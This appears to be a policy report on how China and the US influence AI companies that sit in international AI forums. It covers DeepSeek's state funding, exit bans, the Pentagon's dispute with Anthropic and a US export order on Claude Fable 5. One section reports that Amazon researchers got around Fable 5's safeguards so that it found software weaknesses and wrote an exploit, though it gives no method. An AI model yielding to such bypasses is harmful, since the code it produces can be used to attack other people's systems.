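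The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is poorly suited to this case. If the fifteen members had to be unanimous, a member would be decisive only when all fourteen others voted yes, which would happen once in 16,384 times if they voted at random. Each member would therefore score almost zero, even though it could block any proposal. A bloc of four would score eight times as much as a single member, although it could block no more proposals than its government could alone. Abizadeh and Vetta consider such results a flaw in the measure. They prefer their own Recursive Measure, which also gives members partial credit for results they helped bring about but did not decide.

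A simpler remedy is to separate two kinds of power, as the sociologist James Coleman did in 1971. Felsenthal and Machover define the power to prevent action as the chance that a member could have stopped a proposal that passed. Under unanimity this is 1 for every member, whether or not a company follows it. The power to initiate action is the chance that a member could have rescued a proposal that failed. Followers raise this chance slightly, from 1 in 32,767 for a single member of the fifteen to 1 in 4,095 for the bloc of four, because three possible objectors now vote with the government. The government's chance would be higher still, at 1 in 1,023, if the ten states had never given any company a veto.

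Under consensus, a company seat can still help its home state by letting the company raise objections that the government would rather not make itself. The seat has looked nearly worthless so far because these measures ignore the consequences of using a veto. A government that blocks a text its allies want will annoy them, and may do worse in some other negotiation as a result. If the company's chief executive instead explains that a proposed safety test is technically impossible, and the other governments weaken the test, the home government gets the text it wanted without objecting and keeps its reputation for being constructive. The company doesn't need a veto for this, but the other governments must believe it. If they come to think it is speaking for its home government, they will blame that government for the objection anyway.

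Votes can also matter in a forum that rarely holds them. Critics of voting-power theory objected that the European Union's Council usually negotiates until nearly everyone agrees, which makes the vote almost a formality. Felsenthal and Machover reply that such a negotiation is a series of informal straw polls, held with the formal voting rule in mind. A minister who knows she would lose the vote settles for less. In a mixed forum that could resort to a vote, four aligned seats would strengthen their government's bargaining position in the same way. The argument does not apply to the G7, which has no voting rule.

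### Time, drafting and the look of support

Besides deciding votes, extra seats also bring more speaking time. If ten states share a two-hour meeting equally, each speaks for 12 minutes. If five companies join them, each participant has 8 minutes, and a government and its three aligned companies have 32 minutes between them. Speaking time can be measured from a recording, though leaders' lunches tend to produce no public one. It is harder to measure how much influence the extra minutes bring, since the fourth speech in favour of a proposal probably persuades fewer people than the first.

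Companies may help their government more in drafting, because forums often split into working groups that meet at the same time, and a small delegation cannot attend them all. A government with three companies in the forum can have friendly engineers in four groups at once, and whoever writes a group's first draft decides what the others will argue about. If the forum published each draft and recorded who proposed each change, researchers could count how many of a company's sentences reached the final text, but they would not know whether the government had suggested them.

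The appearance of broad support is the hardest to measure. Suppose that five of the ten states favour a proposal, including one with three aligned companies, and that the other two companies oppose it. The states are tied, but the proposal has eight supporters among all fifteen participants, so a chair summing up the discussion can truthfully report that most of them are in favour. Counting supporters is easier than measuring how the count affects the undecided. Researchers could ask delegates afterwards what had moved them, or show two groups of officials the same proposal, with the supporters' home states listed for only one group.

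Most of this is easier for forums that do vote. The rules alone are enough to calculate voting power, and published votes show how often each company agrees with its government. *Voting power and voting blocs*, which applies the Penrose measure to blocs in a body of 100 members, points out that voting data can make the analysis empirical. No such record exists for an objection that a government left a company to raise. Measuring that would require knowing what the government would have said if the company had not been there.

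## How the Chinese state guides its AI companies

How much China could gain from a company's seat depends largely on whether Beijing can make the company change its position. Beijing has several ways to pressure a company, and some would work much better than others at influencing what a chief executive says in Geneva.

### Party branches and golden shares

China's Company Law requires companies to provide for Communist Party activity on their premises, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more full members work. In a state-owned company, the Party committee decides major questions. In a private one, the branch promotes Party policy and supervises the company's compliance with the law, but has no formal right to approve strategy. The Party counted branches in about 73% of non-state companies in 2017.

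Governments sometimes also assign their own officials to companies. In 2019 the city of Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters, assigned officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba, and said they would act as go-betweens to speed up projects. A Party branch secretary or one of these officials could find out what an executive plans to say abroad and pass on what the Party would prefer, but any threat of punishment for ignoring that preference has to come from elsewhere.

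*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) cites research on China's 100 largest private companies, which found that only five founders or controllers had no formal tie to the party-state. The heads of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have all held seats in the national legislature or its advisory body. A founder who contradicted Beijing at an international meeting would risk that position as well as the company's business.

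Special management shares, usually called golden shares, give the state a formal say in a company's decisions. A state body buys a small stake, often 1%, with special rights such as a veto over investments or senior appointments. Cheng and Lim trace the idea to a 2013 Party proposal for state media companies, which the government later extended to private internet platforms. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has bought such stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, a state-backed entity took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary in 2021 and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance said that it needed the arrangement for a Chinese news licence and that the arrangement did not affect its business abroad.

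The veto that comes with the state's share applies to the subsidiary, which typically runs news or video services in China. A state-appointed director there can block an editor's appointment but has no formal say over whom the parent company sends to a UN meeting. Even so, the parent's managers know that the regulator behind the share also decides whether their next model can go on sale.

### State money in DeepSeek

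DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose models became famous worldwide in early 2025, took no outside money until 2026. It then raised two rounds within months, with state investors in both. The Information reported the details of the second round in *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, and the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi summarised them on 30 October 2026.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
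|---|---|---|
| Total raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| From the national AI fund | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |

Since 2% of 51 billion yuan is about 1 billion, the national AI fund must have been almost the only state investor in the first round. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks invested alongside it in the second.

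Both investments now appear in the company register. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reported that the national fund held 0.28% of DeepSeek in July. If the fund invested its second billion yuan at the round's valuation of about 615 billion yuan, it now holds about 0.4%. The register also shows that a partnership of the other second-round investors holds 17.3% of the company, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. China Mobile contributed 7.65% of the partnership's money, so its interest in DeepSeek is about 1.3%. Together, the state investors have paid for nearly 5% of DeepSeek.

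These stakes carry very little formal control. Liang Wenfeng, the founder, holds about 67.42% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), and a company he owns 99% of manages the investors' partnership. Chinese law requires a two-thirds majority for the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. Liang's shares exceed that threshold, so he can decide shareholder votes alone, and China Mobile's votes cannot change the result.

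In the first round, the national fund had the privilege of investing directly in DeepSeek. Every other investor had to go through an entity held by Liang, give up its votes and accept a five-year lock-up that would end sooner only if DeepSeek went public. The fund's stake is smaller than a typical golden share, and the reports on the two rounds mention no veto or board seat, though shareholder agreements are private and could contain either.

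DeepSeek also seems to have had more bargaining power than its investors. In *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 杨 (2026) reported for the STAR Market Daily that investors who asked for better terms were told there was no room to negotiate, and that the company showed them little information. One state funder stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through the partnership. If the state had been using the round to take control of DeepSeek, it would presumably have insisted on a different structure.

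The investment could still influence what DeepSeek says abroad. The company would find it awkward to attack Chinese policy at a UN meeting while state investors are helping to pay for its chips, and it may want to raise money from them again. But the investors have already paid, and the five-year lock-up in the first round bound them, not DeepSeek. State money probably has more influence over a company that still needs it.

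### Licences, data and secrets

Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration if its service could sway public opinion. The rules also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

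The rules cover a model's output rather than executives' statements, but models age quickly, so waiting months for approval hurts a company. A company with an application pending has good reason not to annoy the regulator, even if nobody has mentioned the forum to it. The pressure is weaker on companies that sell mainly abroad, such as MiniMax, because the rules apply only to services offered to the public in China.

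Foreign governments worry more about the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. Huawei's lawyers argued in 2018 that Chinese law did not let the state order a manufacturer to build back doors into its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that whether a company could refuse matters more than what the statutes authorise, and that the government faces few real legal limits. Clarke's argument is stronger, and I think most readers of the two documents would agree, although neither side could cite a court case that tested the question.

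Article 7 could require a company in a forum to hand over a rival's confidential test results from a working group and keep the handover secret. China's Data Security Law of 2021 instead restricts disclosure abroad. Companies may not give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without permission, and other rules restrict exports of "important" data. A Chinese developer therefore could not freely promise to open its records to an international inspector. Neither law requires a company to support particular proposals, so they affect what it can share or keep confidential more than how it would vote.

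### Foreign sales, relocation and travel

In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports. ByteDance, a private company, said it would comply, and from then on it needed the Chinese government's permission to sell TikTok.

China's rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026) describes supervision of the whole investment process, at a level that depends on the type of investment. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export-control information, notes that the rules cover individual residents as well as companies and forbid investments that endanger national security. The rules also tie outbound investment to existing rules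 on transfers of technology and data.

CISTEC mentions the rules alongside the case of Manus, an AI agent developer that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta then bought it for $2 billion. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, and according to Bloomberg they eventually made Meta undo the purchase. Beijing still had power over Manus after the move to Singapore because it could stop the company's chief executive at the Chinese border.

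A State Council regulation in force since 15 September 2026 gives exit bans a clearer legal basis. Zhou (2026) explains in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that violations of export-control and technology rules can now lead to an exit ban if they could affect national security. CISTEC reads the regulation more broadly and says it allows bans for a threat to national security even without such a violation. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders will learn how China uses the rule only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

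The regulation adds no general requirement to get approval for travel abroad, as 宋 and 管 (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun. Yet Bloomberg reported in September that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had needed approval to go abroad since earlier in the year. Some executives' spouses and children now need it too, even for short trips. These requirements apparently rest on unpublished government instructions and, according to Bloomberg's sources, do not amount to a blanket ban.

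Control over executives' travel may be the state's most useful power in international forums. A government that can stop an executive from flying to Geneva can veto the company's choice of delegate, whoever issued the invitation. An executive who is allowed to go, but whose family needs permission to follow, also has a strong reason to be careful. Keeping someone at home takes less effort than writing a speech for them, but it leaves the company's seat empty and so doesn't give the government a second voice. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Liang had turned down an invitation to the AI summit in Paris. He may have been told to decline, or he may not have wanted to go.

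### How Chinese companies reach international bodies

Some Chinese companies submit proposals to international forums jointly with a ministry. In September 2019 Huawei presented New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, to an advisory group of the ITU. It had submitted the proposal with China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Western governments and many internet engineers opposed New IP, and it did not become a standard. The ministry's name was on the document, so nobody had reason to mistake Huawei's support for an independent opinion.

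The state also guides companies through industry alliances. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, founded in 2017 with the backing of several ministries, published safety commitments in December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies signed them, including Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. The commitments resemble those made at Seoul, which DeepSeek had not signed. The alliance presented an updated version to an international audience in Shanghai in July 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the alliance's secretariat and organised the text of the commitments.

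CAICT also takes part in international meetings itself. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it was one of the institutions behind the new China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CAICT knows a great deal about the companies and can explain their practices in their absence. If a forum gives it a seat as a technical body alongside the Chinese government, China gets a second voice even if no Chinese company has a seat, and a limit on companies would not cover CAICT.

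Hosts can also invite Chinese companies directly, as Britain did for its 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Alibaba and Tencent attended, as did a Chinese vice-minister. Companies look most independent when they are invited this way, so this is also where Beijing would gain most from secretly directing them.

### The case against simple command

Cheng and Lim argue that the Chinese state does not simply give orders to AI companies. They examined company constitutions, contracts and policy documents to see how the state invests in these companies, regulates them and buys from them. Their investment data cover 15 companies that the science ministry named as AI national champions between 2017 and 2019. In December 2024, the state owned an average of 6.17% of each company.

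Even that average overstates the typical stake. Ten of the 15 companies had no state equity, while Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, had 41.6%. Without Hikvision, the average falls to 3.6%. The text also counts three companies with state owners, but the table lists five. More importantly, Cheng and Lim measured ownership at the parent company, so Alibaba and Tencent score zero despite the golden shares in their subsidiaries. The list also predates DeepSeek and Moonshot.

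Minority stakes can give the state influence. China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, and held about 12% by 2021. China Mobile has a director on iFlytek's board and a nominee on the committee that advises on strategy. At the insurer Ping An, the Party secretary of a state shareholder sits on a similar committee, and the company reported adopting all of that committee's suggestions. Cheng and Lim take this as a sign that the committee is influential, but companies tend to describe their committees favorably in annual reports, and the suggestions may not have come from the Party secretary.

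As a regulator, the state often uses money and leniency. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan a year for research and model training. Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis commercially in 2022, before China had national legislation on liability for crashes. Baidu had more than 400 of the taxis in the city by 2024. Companies also help shape the rules. Robin Li of Baidu used his seat in the national advisory body to press for policies favouring self-driving cars, and Pony Ma of Tencent has submitted more than 50 proposals to the legislature. When a Chinese official defends such a policy abroad, a company may have supported it first.

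When the Chinese state buys from AI companies, it is less generous with data than many accounts suppose. Contracts and regulations restrict how companies may use government data, so companies often train on public data, synthetic data or their own. These limits weaken the idea that companies obey the state in exchange for unlimited surveillance data.

Cheng and Lim call the relationship collaborative, but they also find that companies adjust to the state's priorities without formal instructions because they know what officials expect. When a subsidy or penalty depends on that adjustment, the state is still directing the company. Cheng and Lim also suggest that Beijing keeps its stakes low partly so that the companies look independent to foreign regulators. Looking independent would also make a company more convincing as a separate voice when it sides with Beijing in an international forum.

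Chinese AI companies do not always do what officials want. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but that the company went back to Nvidia's for training after technical failures. DeepSeek had tried to comply, but official encouragement cannot overcome every commercial or technical obstacle. Companies also compete hard with one another. After DeepSeek released a cheap model in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and Baidu and ByteDance cut their prices too. Such rivals might well disagree over a technical standard that favoured one of them, as Lenovo and Huawei once appeared to do.

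Dissent on policy has been riskier. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised Chinese financial regulators and the international Basel banking rules at a conference in Shanghai. Ten days later, regulators halted the stock market listing of Ma's finance company, Ant, which would have been the largest in history. The following April, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive conduct. Regulators were also worried about Ant's lending, so the speech was probably not the only reason for these actions. But other executives must have noticed the timing. Similarly, the Cyberspace Administration fined Didi, a ride-hailing company, 8 billion yuan for violating data laws after it listed in New York in 2021, reportedly against regulators' advice.

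Ma and Didi were able to stray from what the state wanted, which is evidence that the state does not constantly command companies. Their cases are also evidence of the consequences of straying. Ma was back in favour by February 2025, when he and Liang both attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs.

### Private companies and companies with state shareholders

ZTE, the only Chinese company on the AI for Good Global Commission, has a different kind of owner from Alibaba, Moonshot or DeepSeek. State aerospace companies own about half of ZTE's largest shareholder, which holds roughly a fifth of ZTE. Through this chain the state has an economic interest of only about 10%, or twice what state investors have in DeepSeek. But ZTE's largest shareholder can nominate directors and vote for them, while most of DeepSeek's state investors have no vote that could change a decision.

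The state can influence ZTE through routine board appointments, and an outsider might never notice. It cannot vote Liang out of DeepSeek, so it would have to withhold a licence, stop people from travelling or open an investigation. These measures are more likely to attract attention and to damage a company that China wants to succeed. Alibaba is in much the same position, with the added risk of a golden share in a subsidiary. Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, so pressure on Alibaba might reach Moonshot indirectly.

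ZTE has state shareholders, while DeepSeek's founder controls the company. ZTE is therefore probably the more dependable ally for Beijing in an international forum. DeepSeek's support is probably more valuable, because other delegates may believe DeepSeek but will discount what ZTE says in support of Beijing.

None of the private companies is free from compulsion, and Beijing could probably make any of them change its position on an issue that mattered enough to the government. That does not show that Beijing directed any particular statement. An Alibaba engineer who argues for open-weight models in Geneva may be repeating the government's line, or may simply work for a company that has given away its models for years and wants others to keep using them.

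## How the United States government binds its AI companies

The United States government influences AI companies mainly by buying their products, testing their models before release and controlling what they export. It has no party branch at OpenAI and no director on Anthropic's board. Nobody designed its purchasing, testing and export powers to influence what an executive says at an international meeting, but a company that needs the government's goodwill has a reason to be careful there.

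### Defence contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI, which develops the Grok models, won awards with the same ceiling that summer. The sums are small for companies of this size, but defence work can lead to other government work. Anthropic obtained clearance for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's later lawsuit against the Pentagon. A month after the Pentagon award, Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to all three branches of the federal government.

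The government can also set terms as a customer. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the clause cannot forbid any use the law allows. OpenAI and xAI gave in to the Pentagon's demands, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. Anthropic refused, and in March the Pentagon began removing its products.

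A software contract can make some positions awkward for the supplier, though it does not oblige the supplier to defend American policy in Geneva. A company that has sold its model to the Pentagon for any lawful use would have trouble arguing at the UN for a ban on autonomous weapons, because other delegates would ask why it had signed the contract.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had already relaxed its usual terms for the Pentagon. Its policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not see how the Pentagon used its models and had no technical means of blocking prohibited uses.

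In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials told Anthropic to remove every limit. It agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft clauses with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering.

Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote the existing laws, so a promise to obey the law protects Americans less than it seems to. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He presented both limits as based on what the company knew about its product, and said it was not second-guessing military operations.

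The Pentagon replied that decisions about lawful military force belong to the government and that no supplier should have a veto over them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

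That is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers. Anthropic did not dispute its right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. But at a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for dangers to national security that the government had normally kept for companies from rival countries such as China. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force it to supply Claude without limits, which would treat the same company as essential to national security.

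Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. The Pentagon issued a formal designation on 3 March and, on 6 March, ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two courts

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

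| | District court, California | Court of appeals, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Measures | Designation as a risk, ban across federal agencies, contractors' boycott | Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's systems and supply chain |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2–1 |

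In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum. By the time of the ruling, its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Their remaining argument was that officials could not trust Anthropic because it had criticised the Pentagon's views on AI in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also observed that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic straight after the designation, despite portraying the company as a saboteur.

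The Pentagon used a company's public criticism as evidence that the company was a security risk. Criticism in a speech at an international forum in Geneva would also be public, so an executive from another company who had followed the case might well decide to leave it out.

The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude's continued use by the department or its contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

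The same court had earlier refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company will usually lose when judges weigh its finances against military needs during a conflict.

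The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, and the appeals court did not rule on the boycott of Anthropic's other business. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while the California ruling should protect Anthropic from the wider punishment. Both rulings may still change. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal in California, and Anthropic told the Associated Press that it was considering further review of its defeat in Washington.

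### The June memorandum

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were under way, Trump extended the Pentagon's position to every national security agency. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. One of these policies requires that no company be able, without the government's approval, to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on. The instruction also covers subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each exception to two White House advisers.

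The memorandum does not define what counts as a pattern of conduct. On a narrow reading, it targets suppliers that could switch a system off, which Anthropic could not do to the Pentagon. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads it more broadly, as an order to drop companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. It also notes that observers largely consider the memorandum a response to the Anthropic dispute.

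Under either reading, a speech at a UN meeting would not breach any of the memorandum's policies. But the officials who decide what counts as a pattern may have heard the speech. A company that keeps its contract through a one-year waiver also has to ask those officials for another waiver the following year.

### Early access to new models

The government also tests models before the public can use them. Under 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology receives major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover other leading developers or provide for publishing the test results.

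Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, widens this arrangement and gives the intelligence services a larger role in it. The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) sets up a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

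All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models. Kerry (2026) reports in the Brookings essay *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that negotiations had cut the review period from 90 days to 30, so the companies had some influence over the terms.

The order could affect what a company contributes to a forum in at least two ways. The first is through secrecy. A developer that learns how its model scored on the classified test probably cannot tell a foreign minister, even if she asks directly about the model's dangers. An American official at the same forum may also know the answer and not share it.

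The choice of trusted partners may matter more. Early access to a powerful model is one of the most attractive things an AI company can offer another country. Before the June suspension, Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to a preview of Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). If Washington helps choose who gets early access, a government that wants it has to stay on good terms with both Washington and the company.

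### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Government testers in the United States and Britain had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it was complying but that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product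 used by hundreds of millions of people. It called the episode a misunderstanding.

#### The legal basis

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Commerce had already used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reported that by several accounts this letter was the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

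The letter relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the use of the regulation odd because it concerns users from certain countries, including China and Russia, while the order also shut out Canadians and Germans. The letter also did not specify which military intelligence uses it was meant to prevent.

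A larger legal question is whether using a model from abroad counts as an export at all. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if the release happens inside the United States. But someone who uses Claude only sends questions and receives answers, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

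The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests the government could also argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face, but thinks a ban on all foreign access could be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work. The Harvard essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". It compares using a model to using software without seeing the source code, which the rules on foreigners inside the United States exempt.

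#### The stated reasons

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's main investors and provides much of its computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said that the method could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also cites an official who said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

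Anthropic tested the method and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models could find the same weaknesses, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, the order kept foreigners from getting help that a Chinese company was already offering them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to the models and the Amazon report could repeat the test.

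Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce, told Congress in July that the decision was not based on a phone call and that the government makes its own assessments. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing centre, was responsible for the assessments. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the officials who signed the letter were much more cautious than the researchers who tested the model.

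Some people suspected that the order was revenge. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But the report came from one of Anthropic's investors, which had little reason to help the Pentagon in its dispute with the company. Officials may have had a real security concern and also been less patient with Anthropic than they would have been with another company.

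#### The conditions for lifting it

On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations in the United States.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The withdrawal letter relied on broader promises from Anthropic, summarised in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). The company promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious uses of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

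Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power. It said some of this continued existing work. The company had its own reasons for wanting closer cooperation. It objected more to how the government had used its power to block models than to the power itself, and days before the order Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, provided that outside assessments supported the decision and rules prevented political favouritism.

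Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as GovCon Wire reported. The word "approve" is surprising because the president had disclaimed any licensing requirement four weeks earlier. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they do not follow the voluntary route.

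OpenAI agreed to restrictions without first receiving a letter. On 26 June it said it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers, at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). OpenAI may have agreed with the officials about the danger, but it had also just seen its main competitor lose its best product for two weeks.

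These promises could affect a company's conduct abroad more than any contract. Suppose a forum discusses whether foreign governments should be able to test American models before release. Anthropic has agreed to settle its release procedures with Commerce, which can reimpose the controls if circumstances change. If Commerce opposes foreign testing, Anthropic could still argue for it, but its delegate would know, without being told by an official, that doing so would put the company's newest models at risk.

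Amodei proposed American leadership at Évian while Anthropic was still negotiating for the return of both models, which made it risky to propose anything else.

### The allies' reaction

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, called the order "another wake-up call" for Europe. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, politicians and other prominent people in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands said that access to the most advanced models had become critical infrastructure and that their countries needed more control over it. Britain and the EU also lobbied Washington for exemptions, according to Chandler (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*. They wanted to regain access to this model in the short term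 and to depend less on American models in the long term.

Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the damage from the Anthropic order to the aftermath of Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. President Obama assured Americans then that the surveillance did not apply to US citizens, which did not reassure people in other countries. Kerry thinks the order repeats the mistake of treating allies as adversaries and undermines the administration's own campaign to sell American AI abroad.

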